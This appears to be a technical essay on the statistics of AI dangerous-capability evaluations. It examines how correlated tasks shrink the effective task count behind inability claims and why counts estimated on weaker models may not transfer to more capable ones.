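# Whether Task Dependence Measured on Current AI Models Holds for More Capable Models

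## Effective task counts and their use in inability claims

AI developers and government institutes test new AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The usual test is a suite of dozens or hundreds of tasks, each of which the model passes or fails. If the model fails them all, the developer can make an inability claim, arguing that the model lacks the capability. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the claim that a system could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards.

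The strength of an inability claim depends on how many tasks the model failed and how much those tasks have in common. Sixty hacking exercises that all begin with the same network scan provide closer to one exercise's worth of evidence than sixty, because a model that cannot run the scan fails all of them. Statisticians account for such redundancy with an effective count. The effective task count of a test suite is the number of independent tasks that would provide as much evidence as the suite itself. When a new model fails every task, evaluators cannot estimate this count from its results, so they have to use earlier models, which are usually weaker. Whether the estimate still holds for the stronger model is an open question, and much of the reassurance from a long run of failures depends on whether it does.

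### The bound from zero passes

The pass/fail matrix is a table of results with a row for each model and a column for each task, where 1 marks a pass and 0 marks a failure. The models in the rows make up the model population. Inter-task correlation is the correlation between two columns. It is high if models that pass one task also tend to pass the other, and zero if passing one does not help predict passing the other. The target model, which is the model someone wants to make a claim about, adds a separate row. In the simplest case for an inability claim, the target model fails every task, so its row is all zeros.

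Suppose for now that the tasks are independent and that the target model passes each with the same probability p. The chance that it passes none of n tasks is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 tasks, the upper limit on the success rate is 4.9%. A model with a higher rate would have passed at least one task more than 95% of the time. Doctors know this result as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had yet to see a given complication. If n is above 30, the upper limit on the risk after n operations without the complication is about 3/n, which is 5% when n is 60.

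In this formula, p is the model's success rate on the wider domain from which the sixty tasks came, not its rate on the tasks themselves, which is zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the assumption explicit by treating the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from an unseen and infinite population of questions. An inability claim needs a similar assumption because the concern is what the model can do beyond the sixty tasks. A 5% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, so a developer has reason to want the upper bound on p to be well below 5%. Redundancy among the tasks raises that bound.

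### The design-effect count

Survey statisticians met this problem long ago, when they interviewed several people from one village and found that neighbours gave similar answers. Their remedy starts from the variance of an average. If n results are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. If every pair of results has correlation ρ instead, each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρσ² to the variance of the sum, and the variance of the average becomes (σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of tasks by it gives the design-effect count:

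n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the number of independent tasks whose average would be exactly as noisy as the average of the actual suite.

For sixty tasks with an average correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 59 × 0.2 = 12.8, so the effective count is 60/12.8, or about 4.7. With 4.7 in place of 60, the zero-pass formula gives an upper bound of about 47%. Sixty failures then support only the claim that the model succeeds less than half the time, rather than the less than one time in twenty that they would support if the tasks were independent. A correlation of 0.2 is plausible. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026), a study of redundancy in AI benchmarks, found average absolute correlations between tasks of 0.13, 0.25 and 0.27 on three coding benchmarks.

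Adding more tasks of the same sort hardly helps. As n grows, the effective count approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives this limit for people's ratings of chatbot answers, where each new rating eventually adds almost no new information. At a correlation of 0.2, the limit is five independent tasks, so a developer who wrote thousands more similar tasks would lower the bound only from 47% to 45%.

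### What the binomial formula leaves out

The weak step in that calculation is the last one, from an effective count of 4.7 to a bound of 47%. The design effect describes the variance of an average, but the bound depends on the probability of zero passes, which the variance does not determine. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), an analysis from a security company's research lab, therefore treats putting an effective count into the binomial formula as a first-order heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model instead.

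*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives a version of that model for questions grouped into families. The AI model has an overall success rate, which the evaluator wants to know. Its success rate on each family is drawn from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and here has the overall rate as its mean. Given a family's rate, passes and failures within that family are independent. A parameter d controls how far the family rates scatter around the overall rate. The correlation between two questions in the same family is 1/(d + 1), so a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to d = 4.

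If the sixty tasks form one such family and the overall success rate is 25%, the rate on the family follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 3, whose density is 3(1 − p)². The chance of no passes is the average of (1 − p)^60 under that density, which is 3 times the integral of (1 − p)^62 from 0 to 1, or 3/63, about 4.8%. Because this is slightly below 5%, the 95% bound is just under 25%, roughly half of what the heuristic gave. On the same assumptions about the family, a model with a true overall rate of 47% would fail all sixty tasks only about 0.2% of the time, not the 5% that the heuristic implies.

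The gap widens as the suite grows. For 600 tasks at the same correlation, the heuristic still gives 45% because the design-effect count has leveled off, while the beta-binomial bound falls to about 14%. The beta distribution assumes that the model has some chance of success on every family, so a longer run of failures always adds evidence.

The heuristic does not always err on the safe side. The overall rate can stay at 25% and the correlation at 0.2 when the scatter comes from a shared obstacle, a single cause such as a missing basic skill or a faulty tool that makes many tasks fail together. This happens if the obstacle blocks the model completely on three families in eight and the model passes 40% of tasks in the rest. The chance of sixty failures in a row is now 37.5%, which is the chance of picking a blocked family, and testing 6,000 tasks from the same family would not lower it. The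 95% bound in this case is about 79%. The same value of ρ is therefore compatible with all these bounds, which differ according to whether the dependence is a matter of degree or all-or-nothing.

The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) uses effective sample sizes in the exact binomial interval for its survey percentages and describes the method as generally conservative, including for percentages near zero. Kaur's reporting template instead uses the actual number of trials in the exact interval and adjusts for dependence in a separate beta-binomial interval. Kaur's approach seems better for inability claims. A national health survey spreads its interviews over many places, but a capability suite may contain only one or a few families of tasks, so a single obstacle can have the same effect as in the example above. The beta-binomial interval still depends on the assumption that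 success rates vary according to a beta distribution, which the correlation alone cannot confirm.

### The participation ratio

A second effective count is in circulation, and it answers a different question. Sha and Zhao start from the pass/fail matrix, subtract from each task its average pass rate across models, and break what remains into principal components. These are independent directions along which the models differ, each with a share of the total variance. The shares are proportional to the eigenvalues λ of the task covariance matrix, and the participation ratio is

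(Σλ)² / Σλ²

The ratio is 1 if one direction accounts for everything, and k if k directions have equal shares. Sha and Zhao call this ratio effective dimensionality and use it to spot redundant benchmarks.

Its relation to ρ is easy to work out when all tasks are equally variable and equally correlated. The correlation matrix then has ones on the diagonal and ρ everywhere else. The eigenvalues sum to n. Their squares sum to the sum of all the squared entries of the matrix, which is n + n(n − 1)ρ². Hence the participation ratio equals

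n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

The formula is the design-effect count with ρ replaced by ρ². For sixty tasks at a correlation of 0.2, it gives 60/3.36, or about 18, compared with 4.7 for the design-effect count. Two evaluators could therefore analyse the same matrix and publish "effective" counts almost four times apart without either making an arithmetic error. The ceilings differ even more, at 25 for 1/ρ² and 5 for 1/ρ.

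The reason is that a weak common tendency accumulates in an average but not in the same way in the spectrum. With sixty tasks at a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the largest component holds 12.8 of the 60 units of variance, a little over a fifth, and the rest is spread thinly over 59 other directions. An effective count of 18 is a reasonable description of how many ways the models differ. But an average over the tasks keeps the common component at full strength, while the others largely cancel. Putting 18 into the zero-pass formula would give a bound of 15%, but neither quantity's derivation justifies that use.

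Sha and Zhao describe the participation ratio as only an upper bound on a benchmark's breadth, conditional on the models tested. They estimate that pass/fail scoring roughly doubles it compared with an analysis that corrects for the coarseness of binary data. Testing few models lowers the ratio, so a published ratio means little without the number of models. By Sha and Zhao's approximation, T entirely independent tasks tested on N models have a participation ratio of TN/(T + N), so sixty independent tasks tested on thirty models would have a ratio of twenty.

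### Dependence within one model and across models

All the formulas so far contain a ρ, and its source matters. One source is the clustering of results within a single model's row. A reading test may put a dozen questions on one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get most of them wrong. Miller accounts for this with the cluster-robust standard error, borrowed from the social sciences. Its square is the ordinary squared standard error plus a term for clustering. To calculate that term, Miller multiplies the two questions' deviations from the model's average score for every pair in the same cluster, adds up the products, and divides by n². If questions in a cluster tend to go right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the results within each cluster are perfectly correlated, each cluster counts as one observation.

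The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, it raised Miller's standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34. That is about a threefold increase, or roughly ninefold in variance, so the test was about as precise as one with a thousand independent questions. On MGSM, which consists of 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages, the standard error rose by a factor of 1.88. On RACE-H, another reading test, the factor was only 1.10, so questions that share a passage evidently need not share much difficulty.

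Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster. Kaur takes an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported 4 prompts out of 328 on which the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and on one of the four prompts the model went wrong in about half of its samples. Those five samples are clearly not independent trials of a model that rarely goes wrong. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values whose methods section reviews this literature, the need to cluster depends on how the evaluator sampled the units, and not just on whether they correlate. The same review gives about fifty clusters as the usual minimum for cluster-robust standard errors, and capability suites often have far fewer. In simulations of small suites by Bowyer and colleagues, the clustered intervals missed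 the true value too often, while a beta-binomial model of the clusters had about the right coverage.

Correlation across models is different from clustering within one model's results. It compares columns of the matrix over many rows, and it can be high even when there is no clustering within any row. Suppose half the models pass any given task with probability 10% and the other half with probability 90%, and each model's results on different tasks are independent. The correlation between any two tasks is then 0.64 across the population but zero within each model. With a correlation of 0.64, the design-effect formula reduces sixty such tasks to an effective count of about 1.5, but for someone who wants to bound one model's success rate, all sixty are independent observations.

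Results on different tasks correlate both because models differ in general strength and because tasks share particular obstacles. A raw correlation matrix does not separate these two sources, and only the shared obstacles weaken the evidence that a run of failures gives about a single model. An evaluator who uses the raw correlation from a very mixed population of models will therefore tend to overstate how redundant the tasks are. Subtracting general strength requires distinguishing it from an obstacle that happens to stop all the weaker models, which is not easy to do from passes and failures alone.

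### Why the count has to come from other models

Measuring the dependence in the target model's own results would avoid the problem, but this is impossible when the model has failed every task. Each product in Miller's formula multiplies deviations from the average score. With sixty zeros, the average is zero, so every deviation and the standard error are zero, whether or not the error is clustered. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the ordinary confidence interval likewise shrinks to a point, which suggests certainty. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for evaluation statistics, resamples whole clusters of questions. This is generally sound, but when every score is zero, every resample is also all zeros.

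If a model fails all sixty tasks, no estimator can determine from those results alone whether the tasks are independent. A model that succeeds 1% of the time on independent tasks has about a 55% chance of failing all sixty, and so does a model that succeeds 45% of the time on tasks that always pass or fail together.

Health statisticians face the same problem when a survey finds no cases of a condition. According to a presentation of the NCHS standards on the website of the US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology (FCSM), NCHS then computes the interval from the nominal sample size and flags the estimate so that an official can decide whether to publish it. This is workable for a health table that an official will review. For capability tests, the same approach would mean treating all sixty tasks as independent and reporting a bound of 5%, the figure most favourable to the developer.

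Evaluators therefore compute inter-task correlations on a population of other models that pass some tasks and fail others, convert these correlations into an effective task count, and apply the count to the target model's failures. Outsiders can seldom check this calculation. Kaur reviewed nine public documents in which AI developers disclosed safety results and found that none reported the dependence structure needed to check it.

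The borrowed count is sound only if it transfers, meaning that an estimate made on the model population remains valid for the target model. Sha and Zhao give a reason to doubt this. They describe the participation ratio as a property of the benchmark and the population together, and say evaluators should recompute it as models change. Estimating a correlation takes several models, so recomputing it would require a set of models about as strong as the target. When the target is the most capable model yet, hardly any such models exist. The bound is sensitive to whether the correlation rises or falls as models become more capable, and by how much. If the correlation is 0.2 among the weaker models but the right value for the target is 0.4, the design-effect bound for sixty failures rises from 47% to 71%. If the right value is 0.05, the bound falls to 18%.

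## Why a measured correlation can change when the underlying dependence does not

A correlation between two tasks can move from 0.2 to 0.4 without any change in the tasks, because evaluators compute it over a set of models and a different set can give a different value. When Sha and Zhao kept only 10 of the 153 models in their data on BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks, the benchmark's participation ratio fell from 29 to 7. In the same study, scores on a mathematics test and a test of reasoning about short stories correlated at −0.64 across 188 mostly well-known models and at about +0.5 across 4,576 models.

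A correlation therefore depends on both the tasks and the models used to measure it. Pass rates, the scoring method, the spread of ability among the models and the number of models all affect it. Some of these effects raise the effective task count and others lower it. An evaluator has to rule out these effects before concluding that the tasks are more or less dependent on one another among stronger models.

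### Tasks that no model passes

The ordinary correlation, applied to passes and failures, goes by the name of the phi coefficient. If pX and pY are the shares of models that pass tasks X and Y, and pXY is the share that pass both, then

φ = (pXY − pX pY) / √(pX(1 − pX) pY(1 − pY))

If no model passes X, the numerator and denominator of phi are both zero. *smartcor* (2026), a paper on choosing between correlation measures, points out that phi is then undefined. A suite built to detect a capability that no model yet has will consist largely of tasks that no model passes.

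Software has to handle undefined correlations somehow, and the usual choices hide the fact that they are undefined. *The Phi-coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient, and the Pearson-Yule Debate* (Ekström, 2011) sets the correlation to zero by convention, on the principle of presuming independence until there is evidence of dependence. That default is reasonable in most sciences, but it favours the developer when the claim is that a model is unable to do something.

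The participation ratio leaves out tasks that no model passes, without any sign that it has done so. After subtracting the task's average pass rate, every model's score on such a task is zero, so the task adds nothing to any eigenvalue. If 45 of the 60 tasks have no passes, the ratio describes only the other 15. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) drop questions on which all models gave the same result. This left 13,382 of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, but the same rule would remove every task from a suite with no passes.

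When models pass none of the hard tasks, evaluators can instead measure correlations on easier tasks of the same kind, or give partial credit for the steps a model completes. If they use easier tasks, they have to assume that the hard ones share obstacles to the same extent, and they can't check this until a model passes some of the hard ones. The resulting estimate could be too high or too low.

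Switching from pass/fail scoring to partial credit has a more predictable effect, as it tends to lower the participation ratio, which estimates the number of dimensions. Takayama and Shimizu simulated a hundred models that differed in a single ability and gave each a hundred questions. The first principal component held 100% of the variance when they recorded each model's exact probability of answering correctly, but only 49% when they recorded passes and failures, because chance affects each answer separately. The participation ratio is exactly 1 for the probabilities, while a first component of 49% allows a ratio as high as about 4. Sha and Zhao found a similar difference on a leaderboard of six benchmarks, where the ratio was 1.66 for continuous scores and 2.65 or 2.96 for pass/fail scores, depending on the threshold. The size of the difference can be measured by scoring the same tasks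 both ways on models that pass some of them.

### Pass rates and phi

Once some models pass, phi, the correlation between passing one task and passing another, depends on what share of them pass. Suppose each model has a hidden score on each task and passes if the score is above a threshold, and the hidden scores on any two tasks follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5. If half the models pass each task, the share that pass both is 1/4 + arcsin(0.5)/(2π), which is 1/3. Phi is then (1/3 − 1/4)/(1/4), or 0.33. If only 5% pass each task and the hidden correlation is still 0.5, 1.22% pass both, compared with 0.25% for independent tasks. Phi is then (0.0122 − 0.0025)/0.0475, or about 0.20.

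| Pass rate on every task | Phi | Design-effect count | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.333 | 2.9 | 7.9 |
| 5% | 0.204 | 4.6 | 17 |
| 1% | 0.121 | 7.4 | 32 |

The hidden correlation is 0.5 in every row, and only the pass rate differs. Phi is still the right input for the variance of an average score, because that average is less noisy, relative to its own scale, when passes are rare. But it is a mistake to apply a phi measured at one pass rate to another.

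This mistake is easy to make with an inability claim, because the upper bound on the success rate can be tens of percent when tasks are dependent. If the older models passed 5% of the tasks, their phi of 0.20 gives a beta-binomial bound of about 25%. But at success rates of about a third, the same hidden correlation produces a phi of about 0.33, which raises the bound to 38%. Using a phi measured on models that rarely pass therefore makes the effective number of tasks too high and the bound too low, which favors the developer.

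Differences in difficulty between tasks have a similar effect. If 20% of models pass one task and 80% pass another, phi cannot exceed 0.25, even if every model that passes the hard task also passes the easy one. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) concludes from such limits that phi is not a particularly useful measure of dependence between yes-or-no outcomes. A suite whose tasks range from easy to hard will look broader than one with the same underlying dependence and uniform difficulty.

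### The tetrachoric correction

In 1900, Karl Pearson proposed a remedy called the tetrachoric correlation, which is the correlation between the hidden scores, inferred from the passes and failures. In the version Takayama and Shimizu describe, the analyst first sets each task's threshold from the share of models that fail it. For each pair of tasks, the analyst then finds the correlation between normally distributed scores that best reproduces the numbers of models that passed both, only the first, only the second, or neither. In the example above, this would recover 0.5 at any of the three pass rates, given enough models.

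The tetrachoric method assumes that the hidden scores exist and are jointly normal. In Pearson's example of 2,081 smallpox patients, the correlation between vaccination and recovery was 0.3 by phi and 0.6 by the tetrachoric method. His former student Udny Yule objected that "all those who have died of small-pox are all equally dead". Pearson and David Heron replied that death and recovery were a crude measure of the severity of the attack, which is continuous.

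Both positions apply to some cases in capability testing. A model that fails a hacking exercise may have been one step or ten steps from the end, so it makes sense to assume a hidden score behind the result. If the testing software blocked the model's network connection, there is no such score, and the failures don't differ in degree. Tetrachoric correlations assume a hidden score, so they are least suitable for the shared obstacles that do the most damage to a claim of inability. Even where a hidden score exists, the correlation can depend on how that score is distributed. *Robust estimation of polyserial correlation coefficients* (2025) notes that, in the related case where only one of the two variables is hidden, different non-normal distributions can yield widely different correlations from the same data.

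The choice between the two measures affects the design-effect count, which depends on the size of the correlation. For sixty tasks, the count is 3.2 at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.6 at 0.6. Ekström argues that the choice hardly matters, since the two measures always have the same sign and, at given pass rates, each value of one corresponds to a single value of the other. That is fair if the question is only whether an association exists.

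The tetrachoric correlation is most useful for converting a measure of dependence from one pass rate to another. An evaluator can convert the older models' phi of 0.20 to a tetrachoric correlation of 0.5, then convert that to the phi of 0.33 that applies at the pass rate in question. The design-effect formula should use this phi rather than the tetrachoric correlation, because the formula concerns the average of passes and failures, not hidden scores.

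The tetrachoric correlation works badly when few models pass. Suppose two of thirty models pass each of two unrelated tasks. There is an 87% chance that no model passes both, and then phi is −0.07, close to zero, but the tetrachoric correlation is −1. Because the analyst fits each pair of tasks separately, the results may not form a valid correlation matrix. Takayama and Shimizu replace such a matrix with the nearest valid one before computing eigenvalues. With a few dozen models and a few passes per task, this replacement could influence the count as much as the data do.

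### Narrow and wide model populations

The spread of ability affects a correlation even when pass rates do not. Suppose a model's score on each task is its general ability plus a part specific to that task, and the specific parts are independent of one another. If ability has variance A across the models and each specific part has variance S, the correlation between any two tasks is

A / (A + S)

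When A and S are equal, the correlation is 0.5. In a group of models with half the spread of ability, A is a quarter as large and the correlation falls to 0.2. In a group with twice the spread, the correlation rises to 0.8. The design-effect count for sixty tasks is 4.7 in the narrow group and 1.2 in the wide one, although S and the tasks are the same in both.

Psychologists call the effect in the narrow group "restriction of range". It is common in admissions and hiring, where the data include only people who did well on a test. *Indirect Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics text, gives an example from people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college admissions tests. The correlation between SAT mathematics scores and ACT scores is above 0.6 in the full group, but only 0.34 among people who scored over 600 on the SAT's verbal section. Frontier models are also a selected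 group, so low correlations among them could mean that strong models have more varied skills, or only that they are close in ability. Charles Spearman's comparison of children in different ability groups raises the same difficulty.

A standard correction estimates the correlation in the wider group. If r is the correlation in the narrow group and u is the ratio of the wider group's standard deviation to the narrower group's, the corrected value is

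ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r at 0.34 and u at 2, this gives 0.59. *On the Effect of Range Restriction on Coefficient Estimation* traces the underlying theorem to Pearson in 1903. Gross and Fleischman write in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated* that the theorem holds when the two variables have a linear relationship with constant scatter around the line and selection depends only on the predictor. Pass/fail results violate the constant-scatter condition because their variance changes with the pass rate. A simpler check is to compare weak and strong groups that have the same spread of ability.

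Grouping models by their total score on the suite also lowers the measured correlations between tasks. If every model in a group has the same total, the variance of the total is zero. By the variance formula behind the design effect, the average correlation between n equally variable tasks must then be −1/(n − 1), whatever the tasks are. This is a negligible −0.02 for sixty tasks, but −0.2 for a leaderboard of six benchmarks. The average correlation gets closer to this value as the range of totals within a group narrows. Evaluators can avoid this problem by grouping models on one set of tasks and computing correlations on another.

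Pooling weak old models with strong new ones when comparing benchmarks raises the measured correlation between them. *Benchmark correlations*, an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It also warns that the range of models substantially affects these figures. Results on METR's time-horizon tasks, which rate models by the length of task they can complete, cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Results for Fiction.liveBench, a reading test, cover only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

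The literature review in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study that found a mean correlation of 0.56 between tasks, using models that ranged from 410 million to 530 billion parameters. Such a wide range of model sizes would make almost any set of tasks look redundant. Incomplete data can add to this distortion. In *A Fast and Loose Clustering of LLM Benchmarks*, clustering benchmarks by their results at first grouped them by release date, and hence by which models people had tested on them, instead of by content.

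Pooling therefore lowers the effective count. The lower count is cautious for a single target model, which has no spread in general ability, so A would be zero in the additive example. Only shared obstacles can link its results, and a narrow group of models comes closer to isolating the effect of those obstacles.

An evaluator can expose pooling by recomputing the correlations among models of similar age or ability, or by subtracting each model's average score as well as each task's. When Sha and Zhao also subtracted the model averages on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the participation ratio rose from 7.9 to 30.8. Part of that increase may be spurious, because subtracting model averages also removes the effect of obstacles that stop all the weaker models.

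### Floors and ceilings

A pass/fail task has variance p(1 − p), where p is its pass rate. This is 0.25 when half the models pass and about 0.01 when 1% or 99% do. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that a benchmark can separate models only while they score in its middle range, and that rapid progress makes this period short. *Interpreting ECI*, Epoch AI's guide to its index of AI capabilities, estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

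As pass rates approach 0% or 100%, the two effective counts can move in opposite directions. Phi shrinks, which raises the design-effect count. But a participation ratio computed from covariances weights each task by its variance, so tasks near the limits contribute little to it. For example, if sixty tasks are independent, and half the models pass each of twenty tasks while 99% pass each of the other forty, the covariance matrix has twenty eigenvalues of 0.25 and forty of 0.0099. The participation ratio is then about 23, whereas it would be 60 if all the tasks had equal variance. The suite's measured breadth would therefore fall by more than half as the forty tasks saturated, even though all sixty stayed independent.

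Variance standardisation, which divides each task's results by their standard deviation, restores equal weights and brings the ratio in this example back to 60. Sha and Zhao used it to compare weak and strong groups of models. It removes only the weighting effect. Phi is already standardised, so it stays low when passes are rare or the range of ability is narrow.

A stricter check is to compare groups only on tasks whose variance is about the same in both, as Sha and Zhao did for SWE-bench Verified. This left them with 70 of 500 tasks. When models improve overall, such a subset consists of tasks whose pass rate barely changed and tasks whose pass rate rose from below 50% to about as far above it, such as from 40% to 60%. A trend that disappears on these tasks was probably due to floors or ceilings. But the subset is small and unusual, and the trend could also have disappeared because these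 tasks behave differently from the rest.

### Too few models

The participation ratio can be at most N − 1, where N is the number of models. After the analyst subtracts each task's average, the results for that task sum to zero across the models, so the last model's result follows from the others. This leaves at most N − 1 independent directions, and the ratio cannot exceed their number. With six frontier models, the ratio is therefore at most five, however many tasks the suite contains.

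The ratio falls well before it reaches the ceiling. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, studied this bias in recordings of brain activity, where the rows are stimuli and the columns are neurons. When all the quantities are large, the relation is approximately

1/measured ratio = 1/rows + 1/columns + 1/true ratio

The true ratio is the ratio that unlimited models and tasks would give. With sixty tasks, a true ratio of 20 gives a measured ratio of 10 with thirty models and 6 with ten. For BigCodeBench, a true ratio of about 37 would give a measured ratio of 29 with 153 models and about 8 with ten. The limited number of models therefore accounts for nearly all of the fall from 29 to 7.

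The bias arises because chance produces correlations even between independent tasks. These chance correlations average close to zero, so the design-effect count stays roughly unbiased, though it is very noisy when there are few models. The participation ratio depends on squared correlations, which cannot cancel out. For independent tasks, they average 1/(N − 1), where N is the number of models. Absolute correlations cannot cancel out either, so chance also inflates their average. Sha and Zhao found an average absolute correlation of 0.13 on BigCodeBench, but with 153 models, independent tasks would show about 0.06 by chance.

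Random variation within each attempt biases the ratio in the opposite direction, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) explains for measurements inside language models. Chun and colleagues remove the sampling bias by averaging only products of entries from different rows and columns, and the noise bias by multiplying results from two separate runs. Running each task twice would allow the same noise correction for AI models. With few models, though, any correction magnifies small errors. For sixty tasks and ten models, the approximate formula gives a true ratio of 20 when the measured ratio is 6, but 15 when it is 5.5 and 27 when it is 6.5.

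Sha and Zhao use two checks for this problem. The first is to cut all the matrices to the same size, 300 tasks and 50 models, before comparing them, which lowered BigCodeBench's ratio from 28.9 to 19.7. The second is a permutation null, which repeatedly shuffles each task's results among the models and recomputes the statistic. Shuffling destroys any dependence but keeps each task's pass rate and the size of the matrix, so a value well below the shuffled ones is evidence of real dependence. With ten models, independent tasks on the scale of BigCodeBench would have a ratio of only about 9, so a ratio of 7 is weak evidence that the tasks overlap. A permutation null does not detect pooling, because the correlations that pooling creates are real features of the model population.

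Adding models solves the problem only if they are unrelated to one another and close to the frontier in ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) takes a hundred models as the minimum for a valid factor analysis and uses 156. Far fewer than a hundred models are at the frontier, and several versions of one base model provide less information than the same number of unrelated models. An evaluator who wants a hundred models therefore has to include weaker and older ones, which widens the range of ability and raises the correlations.

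## How greater capability could make tasks more or less dependent

Tasks may be more or less dependent among stronger models, even after an evaluator has allowed for pass rates, the range of ability and the number of models, because stronger models fail for different reasons than weaker ones. A model that cannot use a command line fails every hacking exercise for that reason. Once it can, it fails only the exercises that need something else it lacks, such as knowledge of a particular encryption flaw, so its failures are less related. But if a model has nearly all of that knowledge and is working with a broken tool, the tool causes most of its remaining failures, which makes them more related again.

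### One shared requirement and many specific skills

A simplified example with a hypothetical task suite shows how large these effects could be. To pass a task, a model must meet one requirement that all the tasks share and have a skill that only that task needs. A fraction s of the models meet the shared requirement. Each model has each task-specific skill with probability q, independently of its other skills and of whether it meets the shared requirement.

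The pass rate on every task is then sq. A model that passes two tasks needs the shared requirement only once but needs both specific skills, so the share that pass both is sq². The covariance between two tasks is sq² − s²q², which equals q²s(1 − s), and the variance of each task is sq(1 − sq). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

ρ = q(1 − s) / (1 − sq)

The fraction (1 − s)/(1 − sq) is the share of failures that occur in models that lack the shared requirement. The correlation is q times that share.

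| What spreads | s | q | Pass rate | Correlation | Design-effect count for 60 tasks | Chance of passing task B after failing task A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared skill | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5% | 0.47 | 2.1 | 3% |
| Shared skill | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.33 | 2.9 | 17% |
| Shared skill | 0.9 | 0.5 | 45% | 0.09 | 9.4 | 41% |
| Specific skills | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9% | 0.01 | 36 | 9% |
| Specific skills | 0.9 | 0.5 | 45% | 0.09 | 9.4 | 41% |
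| Specific skills | 0.9 | 0.95 | 86% | 0.66 | 1.5 | 29% |

In the first three rows, the shared requirement is a skill that spreads from 10% of the models to 90%. As it spreads, the correlation falls from 0.47 to 0.09, and the effective count for sixty tasks rises from about 2 to about 9. When 10% of the models have the skill, 95% of failures occur in models that lack it, which fail every task. At 90%, only 18% of failures occur in such models, and most failures are due to specific skills that are unrelated to one another.

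The correlation falls because task-specific variation increases a lot while the covariance between two tasks stays at 0.0225. The statistical effects do not explain the fall. The shared skill varies just as much across the models when 10% have it as when 90% do, and with a constant hidden correlation, phi would have risen as the pass rate went from 5% to 45%.

In the last three rows, the share of models that meet the shared requirement stays at 90% while the specific skills become more common. The correlation rises from 0.01 to 0.66, and the count falls from about 36 to 1.5. Weak models fail almost everything because they lack specific skills, so the shared obstacle that one in ten also faces makes little difference. Strong models have nearly all the skills, and the obstacle accounts for 69% of their failures. If the obstacle is a broken tool, repairing it would turn about 57 of an affected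 model's 60 failures into passes.

Overestimating the number of independent tasks is a more serious error than underestimating it. An evaluator who carries over a count of 2 from a current model, when the right count for a more capable model is 9, understates the evidence for an inability claim. If the evaluator carries over 36 when the right count is 1.5, they treat one obstacle as 36 independent failures, and any upper bound on the success rate will be far too low.

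### What a failure implies about untested tasks

A high effective count is not purely good news for an inability claim. Dependence reduces how much repeated tests add, but it is also what allows a failure on one task to count as evidence about another that nobody has tested. For any two tasks with the same pass rate p, the share of models that pass both is p² + ρp(1 − p). It follows that the chance of passing task B after failing task A is

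p(1 − ρ)

The correlation therefore equals the fraction by which failing one task lowers the chance of passing the other. This holds for any two equally difficult tasks, not only in the simplified example.

When the shared skill is rare, failing task A cuts the chance of passing task B by nearly half, from 5% to 3%. When the skill is common, failing task A cuts that chance by only about a tenth, from 45% to 41%. The evaluator of the stronger models has about nine tasks' worth of evidence instead of two, but each failure is less informative about tasks outside the suite. The reverse happens when specific skills spread, because the evaluator then has only 1.5 tasks' worth of evidence, but a single failure lowers the chance of passing another task from 86% to 29%.

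A long run of failures can restore the link between failing one task and failing the next. In the population where 90% of models meet the shared requirement and each has half the specific skills, a model that meets the requirement has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of failing ten tasks in a row. A model that does fail ten therefore almost certainly doesn't meet it. Its chance of passing an eleventh is about 0.4%, compared with 45% for a model picked at random.

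How reassuring this is depends on the requirement. If the model lacks a basic understanding of computer networks, it will also fail when an attacker asks it for help. If the test environment has a broken tool, the model will fail any further task that needs the tool in that environment, but an attacker would use a tool that works. A failure therefore implies failure only on untested tasks where the same cause is present, and a correlation computed from passes and failures does not identify the cause.

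### Shared obstacles in tests of AI agents

Most tests of dangerous capabilities now use agents, AI models that work through a task in many steps. An agent runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, logs its actions and scores the result. All the tasks in a suite usually run in the same harness, so they can share many obstacles.

Tool use is the most obvious requirement that tasks share. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of agent logs and reviewed reports from several testing organisations. They write that in many evaluations tool errors account for more than half of failed tasks. In one case, researchers improved results on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing Python packages missing from the default setup.

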